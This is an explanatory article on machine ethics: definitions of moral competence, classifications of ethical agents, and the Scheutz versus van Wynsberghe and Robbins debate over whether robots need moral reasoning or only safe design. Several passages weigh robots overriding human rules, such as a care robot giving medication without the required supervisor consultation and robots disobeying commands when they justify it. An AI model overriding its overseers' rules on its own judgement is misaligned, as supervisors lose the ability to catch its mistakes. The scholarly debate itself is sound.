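# Moral competence in autonomous agents, and what "moral load" means in design

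## What would it mean for a machine to be morally competent?

Moral competence is the capacity to recognise what matters morally in a situation and to judge, act and explain accordingly. Machine ethics, the study of whether and how to give machines this capacity, took shape in the 2000s among philosophers and computer scientists who expected robots and software to act increasingly without supervision. They had in mind situations such as a patient in pain asking a care robot for a medicine it is not allowed to give. Most people would expect a nurse in the robot's place to consider more than the rule about who may dispense drugs.

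Definitions of moral competence differ in what they include. *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents* (Scheutz, 2017) describes it as the ability to judge situations by moral principles, such as norms and values, and to make sound decisions. A norm is a community's shared rule about what is required, permitted or forbidden in a given context. *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (Malle and Scheutz, 2014) also requires the language to talk about norms and the ability to communicate with others about moral matters. A robot that rightly refuses to give a patient medicine but cannot explain why would meet the first definition but not the second.

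### Autonomous agents

In engineering, an autonomous agent is a robot or program that chooses actions without a person approving each one, whether or not it has free will. A typical factory robot does not qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* describes such robots as following completely defined scripts with minimal sensory input. Autonomy increases as a machine takes in more of its surroundings, has more responses to choose from and can change how it works by learning.

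An autonomous agent does not need a body. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) describes how a credit card company's computer blocked Colin Allen's card at a fuel pump near the end of a drive from Texas to California. The computer automatically flagged the account as suspicious because Allen was almost 2,000 miles from home and had left no trail of purchases on the way. An employee lifted the flag after Allen explained by telephone. The stakes were low, but Allen, Wallach and Smit ask how people would feel if an automated medical system denied a relative a life-saving operation.

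The designers of a simple machine can foresee every situation it will meet and decide the right response beforehand. This becomes harder as machines become more complex. Allen and colleagues point out that hundreds of engineers in different companies may work on separate modules, so that nobody fully understands how the assembled system will respond to new inputs. Such a system can end up in a morally charged situation, where its action or inaction can wrong or harm someone, without anyone having prepared it for that. The field's proposed remedy is the artificial moral agent, a machine designed to make moral decisions without a person's input at the time.

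Mitchell Waldrop coined the term "machine ethics" in 1987 in an *AI Magazine* article, where he observed that intelligent machines will embody values whether or not their programmers intend it. Researchers first met to discuss putting ethics into working systems in autumn 2005, at a symposium of the artificial intelligence society AAAI. They presented a learning model for informed consent, an attempt to mechanise the logic of obligation, a neural network for evaluating ethical decisions and a tool for analysing rules through cases. Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* (2009), the first book on building artificial moral agents, called the software then controlling autonomous systems "ethically blind" because no explicit moral reasoning went into its decisions.

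### Kinds of ethical agent

Most later writers start from the classification that the philosopher James Moor sets out in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). An *ethical impact agent* is one whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Even a digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. For example, a cash machine must check the account and then pay out the right sum.

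An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor had to take his example from fiction: Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three built-in laws before they act. A *full ethical agent* also makes such judgements, but has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about something). The standard example is a normal adult human.

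Moor thinks designers should aim for explicit ethical agents, because implicit ones are too little to settle for and full ones may never exist. A cash machine is an implicit agent that acts according to ethics, in that its conduct fits what ethics demands, whereas an explicit agent would act *from* ethics, because moral considerations enter into how it arrives at the action. But in an earlier version, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), Moor conceded that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree, and described explicit agents as having general principles or at least acting as if they had them. If acting as if is enough, a machine could qualify as explicit by its behaviour alone, and the contrast between acting "from" ethics and "according to" it becomes much weaker. The contrast remains if an explicit agent must actually represent moral considerations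 and reason with them.

Others object to the word "agent". Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that Moor's weaker ethical agents are not agents at all. The classification nonetheless still draws attention, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its value for regulation in light of the European Union's AI Act.

Wallach and Allen sort machines along two scales: autonomy, or what a machine can do by itself, and ethical sensitivity, or how well it can detect and respond to morally relevant features of its situation. According to Yale Scientific's account of the scheme, a hammer has neither, while a thermostat can sense temperature and turn on a furnace. Machines low on both scales have *operational morality*, which means their moral significance is entirely in the hands of their designers and users. A child-safety lock is a fair example, since its makers thought about children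 and the lock simply stays shut. Machines with *functional morality* can, to some degree, assess and respond to moral challenges themselves. Full moral agency is a further level beyond that.

A machine can rank high on one of the two scales and low on the other. An autopilot has a good deal of autonomy and almost no ethical sensitivity, while MedEthEx, a program for teaching medical ethics, is sensitive to ethical considerations but has almost no power to act. The two schemes also classify the autopilot differently. Wallach and Allen allow it a measure of functional morality, but in Moor's terms it is only an implicit agent. Moor's categories depend on whether moral considerations figure in the machine's own processing, and a machine can become much more autonomous without any change in that.

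### Moral dilemmas and the trolley problem

People often use "moral dilemma" loosely, for any choice in which every option does harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives a stricter definition, in which the agent ought to do each of two things, can do either, cannot do both, and neither requirement overrides the other. In Plato's example, a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is now out of his mind. He ought to return it, but preventing harm plainly matters more, so this conflict is not a dilemma in the strict sense. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp tells a mother to choose which of her two children will die, and says that both will die if she refuses. The same rule requires her to save each child, and her reasons are equally strong, so neither requirement overrides the other.

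Philosophers disagree about whether any strict dilemmas exist, because two plausible principles together rule them out. Write O(A) for "the agent ought to do A". The argument runs:

1. In a dilemma, O(A) and O(B) are both true, and the agent cannot do A and B together.
2. Whoever ought to do each of two things ought to do both. So O(A and B).
3. "Ought" implies "can". So the agent can do A and B together, which contradicts step 1.

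Those who believe in dilemmas reject the principle in step 2 or the one in step 3. Their opponents keep both principles and say that Sophie's obligation is to save one child or the other, which she can do. They add that a person can be unsure which requirement prevails even when one of them does. The dispute matters to anyone programming a robot, because a theory that generates dilemmas will sometimes recommend incompatible actions, and the robot can carry out only one of them.

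A posed scenario is a test case whose author fixes the facts, options and outcomes in advance. The trolley problem is the best-known example in this literature. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. Foot compared the driver with a judge who can stop rioters from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Steering towards the one man seems right and framing the innocent man seems appalling, though each act sacrifices one person to save five. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) replaced the driver with a bystander who can throw a switch, and gave the problem its usual form by asking why the bystander may turn the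 trolley when a surgeon may not cut up one healthy patient to save five others with his organs.

Foot's answer rests on a difference between duties. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge would be injuring someone to help others, and the duty not to injure is generally stricter than the duty to help. So on Foot's account the tram case is a dilemma only in the loose sense, because it is clear what the driver should do. Thomson's bystander is a problem for this answer, because a bystander who does nothing only lets five people die and kills nobody, yet Thomson thinks it permissible to throw the switch. Foot also remarked that in real life it would hardly ever be certain that the man on the track would be killed, since he might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel.

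### From moral theory to design

Designers draw on three families of moral theory. Consequentialist theories judge an action by its results, and the best known of them, utilitarianism, favours the greatest good of the greatest number. Duty-based theories, of which Immanuel Kant's is the model, hold that some actions are required or forbidden even when breaking the rule would produce a better overall result. Virtue theories start from character and judge an action by whether an honest, brave or kind person would do it. People's ordinary moral judgements do not consistently follow any one of these theories. *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (Wallach, 2009) reports that most people say they would switch a train to another track to save five people, but only a small percentage would push a large man off a bridge to stop it, although either act would sacrifice one person to save five.

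*Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) sets out the three design strategies that the field still uses. In *top-down* design, engineers build the system's controls around a rule, standard or theory. In *bottom-up* design, the system learns from experience without explicit moral rules, for instance by trying out actions and receiving rewards for the praiseworthy ones. *Hybrid* design combines the two. A top-down care robot might have a rule against giving medicine without a prescription. A bottom-up one might learn from many examples of what good nurses did, and a hybrid might learn the same way but with a few fixed rules limiting its actions.

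Top-down design is attractive because people can read the rules. It also forces the designer to decide which rules are hard constraints that the machine must never break and which are soft constraints that may give way to other goals. Allen and colleagues call the likely result a "bounded morality", inoffensive as long as every situation fits what the designers predicted. Broad rules cover more situations but cause other problems. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, and Moor notes that a robot applying it thoroughly might have to roam the world preventing harm, or keep interfering with its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk.

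According to a post on the robotics site Robohub, a robot with consequentialist ethics seems feasible, while one based on duties or virtues is much harder to imagine building. Wallach is less hopeful, because the full utilitarian calculation would require extensive knowledge of the world and of human psychology, and an enormous amount of computing. Both views can be right, because a robot can manageably compare four possible movements by how close each brings a person to a hole in the floor, but not estimate how a refusal would affect a patient's health, trust and dignity.

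Bottom-up design may be unreliable. Allen and colleagues observe that bringing up children does not dependably produce moral adults, so there is reason to doubt that training would do better with machines. In 2009 Wallach thought the learning algorithms of the day fell far short of even very young children. Language models have since learned from large bodies of human text to give moral assessments on almost any subject. Their developers also bring in principles from above by choosing and correcting the examples, so in practice these systems are hybrids of top-down and bottom-up design.

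### Behaviour, reasoning and responsibility

Arguments about moral machines often conflate three questions: whether a machine can behave acceptably, whether it can reason morally, and whether anyone can properly hold it responsible. Answering yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

Moral performance is acceptable behaviour, whatever process produces it. A cash machine that never pays out the wrong sum performs well within its narrow task without any reasoning. Allen and colleagues define the engineering task as getting artificial agents to act as if they were moral agents, and they postpone the question of whether a machine could be genuinely ethical. They think performance in a complex setting will take more than ordinary product safety because, to minimise harm, a system must identify possible harms and choose its actions accordingly. This claim concerns what good behaviour requires,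 so people can dispute it without settling any question about machine minds.

Moral reasoning concerns how the machine arrives at what it does. Moor thinks this doesn't require consciousness, because a chess program plays well without it by receiving the relevant information and processing it well. Since people disagree about the right verdicts, Moor would test a robot chiefly by asking it to justify its decisions and comparing its reasons with those of good human judges. The comparison with chess is weaker than it looks, because the rules of chess determine who has won, while ethics has no agreed result to check a justification against.

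Responsibility is separate from competence. A toaster that catches fire is not to blame, though its designers may be, and Allen and colleagues think the same could hold for an autonomous system that unknowingly causes harm. Moor would hold a robot causally responsible, which means finding the fault in it and repairing or reprogramming it. That may prevent the next accident, but it doesn't settle who owes the injured person an explanation or compensation. Competence also doesn't settle who should decide. In Moor's example, a robot might be able to choose someone's next meal, but she could still justifiably want to choose it herself. *Moral load* has no settled technical definition, but here it means how much moral decision-making and accountability a design places on a machine or a person.

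## Why might an ordinary robot need moral reasoning, and would safe design do instead?

Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, argues in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures* (2016) that even robots that clean floors and carry boxes will need moral reasoning, because any everyday decision can become morally charged. The case for giving machines moral competence often starts instead with hospitals or battlefields, where lives are at stake. Scheutz's critics reply that engineers have always dealt with dangerous machines by making them safer or keeping them away from people they might hurt.

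### The argument from an open world

The argument can be set out in seven steps:

1. Robots increasingly decide what to do without a person's approval.
2. The world is "open": people, objects and events turn up that designers did not anticipate.
3. Designers therefore cannot foresee every situation their robots will meet.
4. Built-in precautions prevent harm only in the situations that the designers considered.
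5. Any everyday decision can become morally charged, so robots will sometimes harm people in situations for which nobody prepared them.
6. The methods by which robots currently choose actions take no account of moral considerations.
7. Short of a ban on autonomous robots, which Scheutz thinks unrealistic, the only way to minimise harm is to build robots that recognise and resolve morally charged situations much as people do.

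Scheutz does not think learning solves this problem. A robot that learns as it works can adapt to surprises, but its designers then have even less control over what it does.

Scheutz's examples are hypothetical but involve robots already in use. In one, a cat jumps onto a vacuum-cleaning robot that has stopped. The robot starts moving again quickly, and the frightened cat sprains its ankle jumping off. In another, a safety precaution causes the injury. A warehouse worker is about to dash past a delivery robot when its obstacle avoidance detects the worker and stops the robot suddenly, and the worker runs into it. Scheutz also counts emotional harm, as when a robotic baby doll cries so realistically that the toddler playing with it starts crying too.

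All these robots are implicit ethical agents in Moor's sense, because their designers built in precautions for some situations. None of them detects that it has hurt anyone, so none can learn to avoid doing it again.

The examples support the claim that precautions fail in unforeseen cases, but they give much less support to the conclusion that robots need moral reasoning. The vacuum robot cannot detect the cat, so it could not reason about the cat however sophisticated its ethics. If it could detect the cat, a simple rule against starting while something is on top of it would be enough. Scheutz could answer that engineers would add this rule only after the injury, and that there will always be another case nobody has thought of. But a robot with moral reasoning would also have to recognize the new case as a moral one, and its designers would have to equip it to do so in advance.

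### Repairing a decision rule

Scheutz next considers whether engineers could repair a robot's decision-making with a few extra rules. He assumes that the robot can tell what situation it is in and which actions are impermissible there. He presents the rules abstractly, but they could apply, for example, to a hospital delivery robot when a patient has collapsed in the corridor in front of it.

1. The original rule is "in situation S, do action A". Here A is driving on, which would injure the patient.
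2. The engineers add a list of impermissible actions, ImpAct, and change the rule to "in S, do A unless A is in ImpAct". The robot no longer drives on, but it may now do nothing. That can also be wrong, for example if the robot is blocking the doctors' way.
3. The engineers add "no action" to ImpAct. The robot must now do something else, such as reversing. But that may be impermissible too, because a nurse may be standing behind it.
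4. The engineers define the set of permitted actions as PermAct(S) = {A : A is applicable in S and A is not in ImpAct}, and have the robot choose the best action in this set. This works if the robot can pull into a side room. If every option is impermissible, including inaction, the set is empty and the rule gives no result. The robot then stands still, which is one of the things the engineers had ruled out.
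5. The engineers let the robot fall back on whichever action has the highest utility, the score by which it ranks its options. A delivery robot's utility may mostly reflect punctual deliveries, so the fallback could send it over the patient.

Scheutz also objects to the last repair. He cites the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's dictum that rights trump utility, and infers that killing a person should never be among the options a robot weighs. This creates a difficulty for his own position, because if every available action will probably kill someone, excluding all killing again leaves the robot with no options.

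The sequence shows that a list of forbidden actions cannot guide a robot when everything it could do is on the list. The robot then needs some ranking of bad options. But it may not have to work out the ranking itself, because the hospital's engineers could decide beforehand that blocking a corridor for a few seconds is better than hitting anyone. Whether they could do this for every situation depends on how varied the robot's surroundings are.

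### The trouble with a moral utility function

A more ambitious fix is to give the robot a "moral utility function" that would score situations and sequences of situations by their moral benefits and harms. The robot could then choose the action with the best expected score. Scheutz doubts that this would work even if someone could define the function.

One problem is that the robot may not know how much harm an action would do, and finding out may itself put people at risk. Scheutz imagines a military transport vehicle that is carrying wounded people when missing soldiers call for rescue from behind enemy lines. The vehicle needs to know how strong the enemy forces are to judge whether a rescue is feasible, but a detour to find out would endanger the wounded on board.

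Another problem is how to combine moral costs with ordinary ones such as energy. Suppose a robot finds a severely wounded person and can either carry them to hospital or call for help and wait. For illustration, give carrying a moral cost of 10 and waiting, which risks the person's death, a moral cost of 50. If carrying also uses 30 units of energy and waiting uses none, the totals are 40 and 50, and the robot carries the person. If carrying uses 45 units, the totals are 55 and 50, and the robot waits. The fault Scheutz has in mind is that the extra energy changes the robot's decision although nothing about the wounded person has changed.

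The designers could tell the robot to ignore energy when a life is at stake. But then the weight given to energy depends on how morally serious the situation is, and the utility function was supposed to handle that weighting. They could also have the robot compare moral costs first and use other costs only to break ties, but then it would run down its battery to spare someone a trivial annoyance.

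A robot may also have to respond to a sudden event before it can finish calculating. Designers can compute strategies in advance for a limited domain, but not for an open world where new situations keep arising.

A robot that reasoned with norms and values would face most of these difficulties too, because it would also lack information and have to act quickly. Scheutz needs reasoning with norms to be less demanding than calculating utilities, and in some cases it probably is. For example, a norm against abandoning a wounded person to save energy requires no numbers. But he does not show that such norms would be enough in general, or that a robot could apply them faster.

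### The care robot and the car

Scheutz then argues, with two examples, that moral dilemmas would remain even if engineers solved all these technical problems. He uses "dilemma" loosely, for situations in which moral requirements conflict and people disagree about what is best.

In the first case, a robot cares for a largely immobile person at home. It prepares food, feeds the person, makes sure they take their medicine and alerts a remote supervisor if their health gets worse. It aims to keep the person's pain as low as possible, but it must consult the supervisor before giving any medication. One morning the person is in excruciating pain and asks for pain medication. The robot knows that the medication would be appropriate and have no side effects, but it tries repeatedly to contact the supervisor and fails. It can either give the medication without consulting the supervisor or follow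 the rule and let the person suffer needlessly.

In the second example, a self-driving car is travelling along a busy street when a boy runs out after his ball. The car calculates that it will probably hit him and that braking alone will not prevent this. It decides to swerve into a parked car, but a person is inside. The car will probably kill the boy if it goes straight, or the person in the parked car if it swerves.

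Scheutz asks what a human would do in each case. He thinks a human carer's decision would probably depend on how severe the pain was. It would also depend on the carer's empathy, willingness to ignore strict orders and ability to justify doing so to the supervisor afterwards. He concludes that people handle such cases by reasoning with explicit ideas of obligation, norm and value, helped by moral emotions, and that robots should do something similar. He admits that the human driver is an inexact comparison, because a driver also considers their own safety.

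The care robot is a much better example for his purpose. The rule about consulting presumably exists to protect the patient from harmful medication, and moral reasoning could help a competent carer see that it serves no purpose when the medication is harmless. But the robot in the example is given the knowledge that the medication is harmless. A real robot can be confident and wrong about a drug, and a supervisor is there partly to catch that kind of mistake. A robot that skipped the consultation whenever it was confident would remove much of the protection.

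The car example offers very little basis for moral reasoning, because two strangers face probable death and Scheutz describes no other morally relevant difference between them. A human driver would also have no time to deliberate, so the case is not evidence that people resolve such emergencies by moral reasoning.

Scheutz closes with nine open questions. He asks how a robot can detect that a context is morally charged, that particular actions are impermissible, or that all its possible actions are. He also asks what representations moral reasoning requires, how to choose the best of several impermissible actions, and how to include moral values in calculations of utility. Two more questions concern the burden of gathering and processing enough information and the difficulty of reaching a sound decision within a time limit. The last is whether people will accept moral robots. He has some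 evidence on this from his earlier experiments, in which people accepted a robot disobeying commands for the sake of the team's goal as long as the robot justified it.

He concedes that nobody yet knows what human moral competence consists of, but he thinks robotics cannot wait for psychologists and philosophers to agree. A year later, Scheutz reported that no existing cognitive architecture (the software framework that connects a system's perception, reasoning and action) had even rudimentary moral competence. He called for it in every cognitive system intended for human social settings.

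### The case for safe design

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins give the most direct reply to Scheutz in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018). They examine six reasons that machine ethicists have given for building artificial moral agents, reject all six, and call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

Critics first object that Scheutz's argument would apply to too many machines. If a robot needs moral reasoning because it could harm someone, then industrial robots need it, since they have injured and killed people. If harm includes the misuse of personal data, which can stop people getting a mortgage or expose them to blackmail, then every television, fridge and kettle connected to the internet needs it too. The critics call this conclusion untenable.

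The objection is partly unfair, because Scheutz is writing about machines that choose what to do, unlike a kettle. But his conclusion covers autonomous robots in general, including his vacuum robot, which does make such choices. It is hard to believe that a robot needs a theory of obligation to clean floors.

Their second objection is that engineers already have ways of dealing with dangerous machines. They add safety features, such as the sensor that stops a lift door from closing on someone or the guard around a lawnmower's blades. They also limit where people use a machine, for example by keeping chainsaws out of nurseries. The same method can handle unpredictable software. The designers of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, may not know what move it will make next, but this creates no moral problem because it can only play Go.

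Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that if the aim is to prevent harm, the subject is safety and there is no reason to call the machine moral. They add that calling a robot moral encourages people to believe it cares about them.

Their third objection is that machines can be useful in morally charged situations while people keep the moral role. A therapy dog in a home for the elderly could hurt someone, and its trainers make sure that it is safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Their other example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs in the caller's speech and breathing that someone may be having a heart attack. A life may be at stake, but the program only informs the telephone operator, who decides what to do.

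### Safe robots that still do wrong

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) contains separate replies to the critique from each of its eight authors. They disagree about much, including whether anyone should put moral machines into use, but they all think the research is worthwhile. The philosopher Paul Formosa and the computer scientist Malcolm Ryan, both at Macquarie University in Australia, then replied to van Wynsberghe and Robbins at greater length in *Making Moral Machines*.

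Formosa and Ryan accept that a toaster only has to be safe, although it can burn people. They reject the further claim that no harmful machine should have moral reasoning, and call the choice between safety and morality a false dichotomy. In their view, safety may not be enough in three kinds of case:

- Harm will happen if the machine does nothing, as when someone has fallen into a river.
- The machine must weigh one person's safety against another's, as when a robotic triage nurse has too little medicine for everyone who needs it.
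- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient chooses not to take medication.

They also require that leaving the judgement to a person be impossible, too slow, too inefficient, or otherwise unnecessary or inappropriate.

Cases of inaction are the least convincing of the three. In Poulsen and colleagues, the roboticist Alan Winfield imagines a passer-by who sees a child about to walk into a large hole in the pavement and stops her. The action keeps the child safe, but Winfield says the intention behind it also makes it moral. He grants that robots have no intentions but says the robot would embody its designers' good intentions. A lawnmower's guard does too, so this does not distinguish a moral robot from a safe one. Sprinklers also act to prevent harm, without any moral reasoning.

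*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a package-delivery robot that can save a person from drowning only by risking pushing someone else off a bridge. The rescue may be morally required, but it would hardly be safe. A robot that treated safety as an absolute constraint would let the first person drown. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, two early machine ethicists who also contributed to Poulsen and colleagues' paper, give a milder example. A robot looking after a young child might rightly push him down, hurting him a little, to stop him running in front of a speeding car.

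The critics' hardest problem is that safety can conflict with other values. The philosopher Fabio Fossa, another of the eight authors, imagines a patient who is very ill but whose judgement is unaffected. A robot feeds her and gives her water without hurting her physically. She decides to stop eating and let herself die, but the robot keeps feeding her. The robot is safe in the ordinary engineering sense, but many people would say that it wrongs her.

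Van Wynsberghe and Robbins can hardly dismiss this example, since they insist that ethics is about more than safety. They could still reply that the designers should have made the robot stop when a patient of sound mind refuses food. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas, also writing in Poulsen and colleagues' paper, explains that programmers would use ethical principles to write rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x", and the robot would only have to establish the facts. Fossa's example therefore shows that designers must aim for more than safety, but it leaves open whether the robot has to do any of the moral reasoning.

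Some designs combine the two approaches. Poulsen suggests an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the steering, out of respect for their independence, but takes back control if they are about to hit something. Always putting safety first is sensible for a wheelchair, but a robot with the same fixed priority could not attempt the rescue at the bridge. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making* allows designers to teach a robot moral reasons that override certain safety constraints. This makes the rescue possible, but it also means the constraints no longer hold in every case.

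### Who has the moral role?

Fossa thinks that whether a machine has a moral role depends on its task, and that van Wynsberghe and Robbins are wrong to treat the role as something people can give or withhold once the machine is doing the work. If a task requires moral agency when a person does it, fully automating the task hands the moral role to the machine. Corti has no such role because it is not autonomous and an operator still does most of the work, but a fully automatic emergency service would have one.

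Designers could have a machine freeze whenever a situation calls for moral evaluation, but Fossa points out that it would then no longer work autonomously and would lose much of its appeal. For self-driving cars he sees three options: forbid them, build them without any moral sensitivity, or build them with some. He prefers the last.

This answers the therapy dog example well. The dog does not replace a nurse, and people remain in charge of the patient's care, whereas a robot that looks after someone alone at home has taken over the nurse's task, including the parts that call for judgement. The Andersons accept the distinction between a charged situation and a moral role, and they agree that people should sometimes stay in control, for example where there is no agreement about what is ethical. They use "inevitable" to mean only that people are already developing autonomous machines whose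 actions matter ethically, so a need for machine ethics will arise.

A trial in Copenhagen shows one way to leave the role with a person. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a program that, like Corti, listened to emergency calls. Every second it estimated the probability that someone's heart had stopped, and raised an alert when the estimate passed a preset threshold. The researchers randomly chose whether the dispatcher would see the alert, and dispatchers who saw it were free to ignore it.

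Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of 318 confirmed cardiac arrests when the alert appeared on their screens and 90.5% of 336 when it did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all the calls it processed, the program detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests and the dispatchers 77.5%. But fewer than one in five of the program's alerts were correct, compared with more than half of the dispatchers' own suspicions. If dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent out 1,519 more ambulances, an increase of 2.7%.

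The dispatchers kept the final decision, as van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend, and the program's greater sensitivity made little difference to the result. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also describe the operator as holding all the responsibility for the decision, which is too simple because whoever set the program's threshold had already balanced missed cardiac arrests against needless ambulances. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a review, reports that emergency services around the world have since introduced AI assistance for dispatchers, and that up to a quarter of cardiac arrests go unrecognised in the first call when dispatchers rely on traditional methods.

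A dispatcher has at least a few seconds to consider an alert, but Formosa and Ryan argue that a self-driving car in an emergency has no time to consult anyone. Ben Byford, another contributor to the replies, adds that passengers are unlikely to stay alert enough to take over at short notice.

### Restricting where the robot works

If nobody can supervise the machine in time, its makers can still limit where it works. *AI and the path to envelopment* (Robbins, 2019) develops this part of the critique. In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space a robot can reach. The philosopher Luciano Floridi extended the term to fitting an environment around a machine's limited abilities. A dishwasher, for example, succeeds because it works inside a closed box. A humanoid robot washing up in a kitchen would keep meeting new situations, and might mistake a tablet computer for a plate.

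Robbins says that people can envelop a machine if they know its training data, inputs, function, outputs and boundaries, even if they don't know how it reaches its decisions. He describes Corti's output as simply true or false. If it misses a heart attack, the caller is no worse off than without it. A triage robot that talked to patients and decided their place in the queue would face so many possible inputs that nobody could predict the harm it might do. Robbins thinks it is unethical to use a machine whose envelope is too difficult to build.

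A robot vacuum cleaner is one of his examples of a machine with clear boundaries, since it stays on one floor of a home, where its owner can look for likely problems. These boundaries did not prevent a surprise, because Scheutz's cat was on the same floor, but they helped keep the possible damage small. Keeping damage small is a reasonable standard for many household machines, and it does not require designers to foresee every case.

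Cars are much harder to envelop. Robbins says a properly enveloped self-driving car would need roads without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers, and signs and markings that transmit signals to the car. Formosa and Ryan object that this could make people less safe overall, because people outside the special zones would still depend on human drivers, whom Formosa and Ryan consider more dangerous. Even inside a zone, one car might break down in front of another, or a person or animal might enter.

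Much of this disagreement is about which risks are acceptable. Formosa and Ryan would accept a machine that sometimes kills people in unforeseen ways if it saves many more lives than it takes. Robbins would not accept it merely because fewer people died overall, and he finds it disturbing that a car might hit a barrier or a pedestrian for reasons nobody knows. Better evidence about accident rates would help show whether a machine meets Formosa and Ryan's condition, but it would not refute Robbins's objection.

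Rosas argues that a machine needs explicit moral reasoning of its own only when it can learn about facts of every kind and move about freely. In a limited domain, such as dispensing cash, programmers can work out all the rules the machine needs. He thinks this would hold even for a program that sent ambulances by itself, provided it could judge the medical facts as reliably as a person. Winfield, by contrast, gives complexity no special weight, because all robots behave somewhat unpredictably in a world with people in it.

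### Which steps survive?

The dispute does not undermine the claims that the world is open, that designers cannot foresee everything, and that precautions fail outside the cases foreseen. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins even give an example that supports these claims. A car has a breathalyser that stops the engine from starting if the driver has been drinking. A woman who has had a few drinks tries to drive away from a violent partner, but the car will not start. They use the case to show how hard it is to say what a machine ought to do, but it also shows a precaution doing harm in circumstances its designers may not have foreseen. Poulsen would still not let a breathalyser make moral decisions, because a wrong decision could kill other people.

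The claim that any everyday decision can become morally charged is true if harm includes everything from a sprained ankle to a crying toddler. But because this applies to nearly every robot, it doesn't help us decide which robots need moral reasoning. Fossa's question about what the task would demand of a person is more useful, as are the three kinds of case Formosa and Ryan describe.

Scheutz's conclusion that moral competence is the *only* way to minimise harm does not hold, because he considers just one alternative, a ban on all autonomous robots. People can also add a sensor, limit where a robot works, leave some decisions to a person or keep a particular robot out of a particular job. The Andersons would not let a machine work autonomously in a domain where people disagree about the right course of action. Scheutz defines his dilemmas partly by that kind of disagreement, so their policy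 would rule out autonomous machines in many of the situations on which he bases his case.

Moral reasoning also brings risks. Winfield reports that he and a colleague turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one by changing less than one line of its code. Still, he thought a moratorium on selling explicit ethical agents would be premature, because in 2019 they existed only as a handful of laboratory prototypes.

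Dennis and Slavkovik (2018) reach a more limited conclusion than Scheutz. They think implicit ethical agents are clearly better where they are possible, because people can evaluate a machine's moral choices while building it and give assurances about what it will do. In their view, explicit moral agency is the only option when the machine's surroundings are too unpredictable or complex for that. The vacuum robot does not meet this condition, because the harm it can do is limited and a few more rules would prevent most of it. The case is stronger for the care robot, which works alone in someone's home and has to decide how to treat a person in pain when it cannot reach anyone for advice.

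## What abilities make up moral competence, and what do people expect of a robot?

A care robot that cannot reach its supervisor has to know which rules apply, notice that they conflict, choose what to do and later explain the choice. Scheutz and Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, treat these as separate abilities. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015), Malle and Scheutz divide moral competence into five elements:

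- a system of norms
- a moral vocabulary
- moral cognition and affect, meaning judgements of what others have done and the feelings that go with them
- moral decision making and action
- moral communication

In an earlier version, Malle and Scheutz listed four elements because they counted norms and moral language as one. In *Learning How to Behave*, they later described norms and vocabulary as the constituents of moral competence, and judgement, action and communication as activities that draw on them.

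Malle and Scheutz list what ordinary people expect of one another morally, assuming that people will expect at least some of it from robots. They don't claim that the list defines "true" moral competence. They separate competence from moral agency, for which philosophers have proposed criteria such as consciousness and free will. In their view, competence can be partial, so a robot might judge other people's conduct well but be unable to plan its own. They predict that people will treat a robot as a moral agent, and blame it, if it seems to have a system of norms and at least one other element of moral competence.

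### Norms

People know thousands of norms but think about very few of them at any moment. Malle and Scheutz suggest that each context activates its own bundle of norms. People recognize the context from cues such as the place, the time of day, their roles, how well they know each other and what they are doing together. A nurse who enters a patient's room at night will usually knock and speak quietly, but not if the patient has just called for help. A robot would have to use the same cues to retrieve the right norms, which Malle and Scheutz call a "vexing computational problem". It would have to do this before any moral reasoning, because a robot that mistakes an emergency for an ordinary night will reason from the wrong norms.

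Norms also differ in how strongly they bind. Malle and Scheutz describe a hierarchy with concrete rules at the bottom (don't eat with your fingers), principles in the middle (be polite to the elderly) and abstract values such as respect and fairness at the top. Lower norms put higher ones into practice, and at each level some norms matter more than others. This order can change with the context. Respect for a patient normally means waiting outside until she answers, but if she has fallen it may mean going straight in. So besides a list of what is allowed and forbidden, a robot needs some measure of how much each norm matters in a given context.

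People keep learning norms throughout their lives. According to Malle and Scheutz, people learn them by observing what others expect and punish and how reliably others conform, as anyone does after moving to a new country. *Learning How to Behave* argues that nobody could program the whole network of human norms in advance, so robots will have to learn the norms of the setting they work in.

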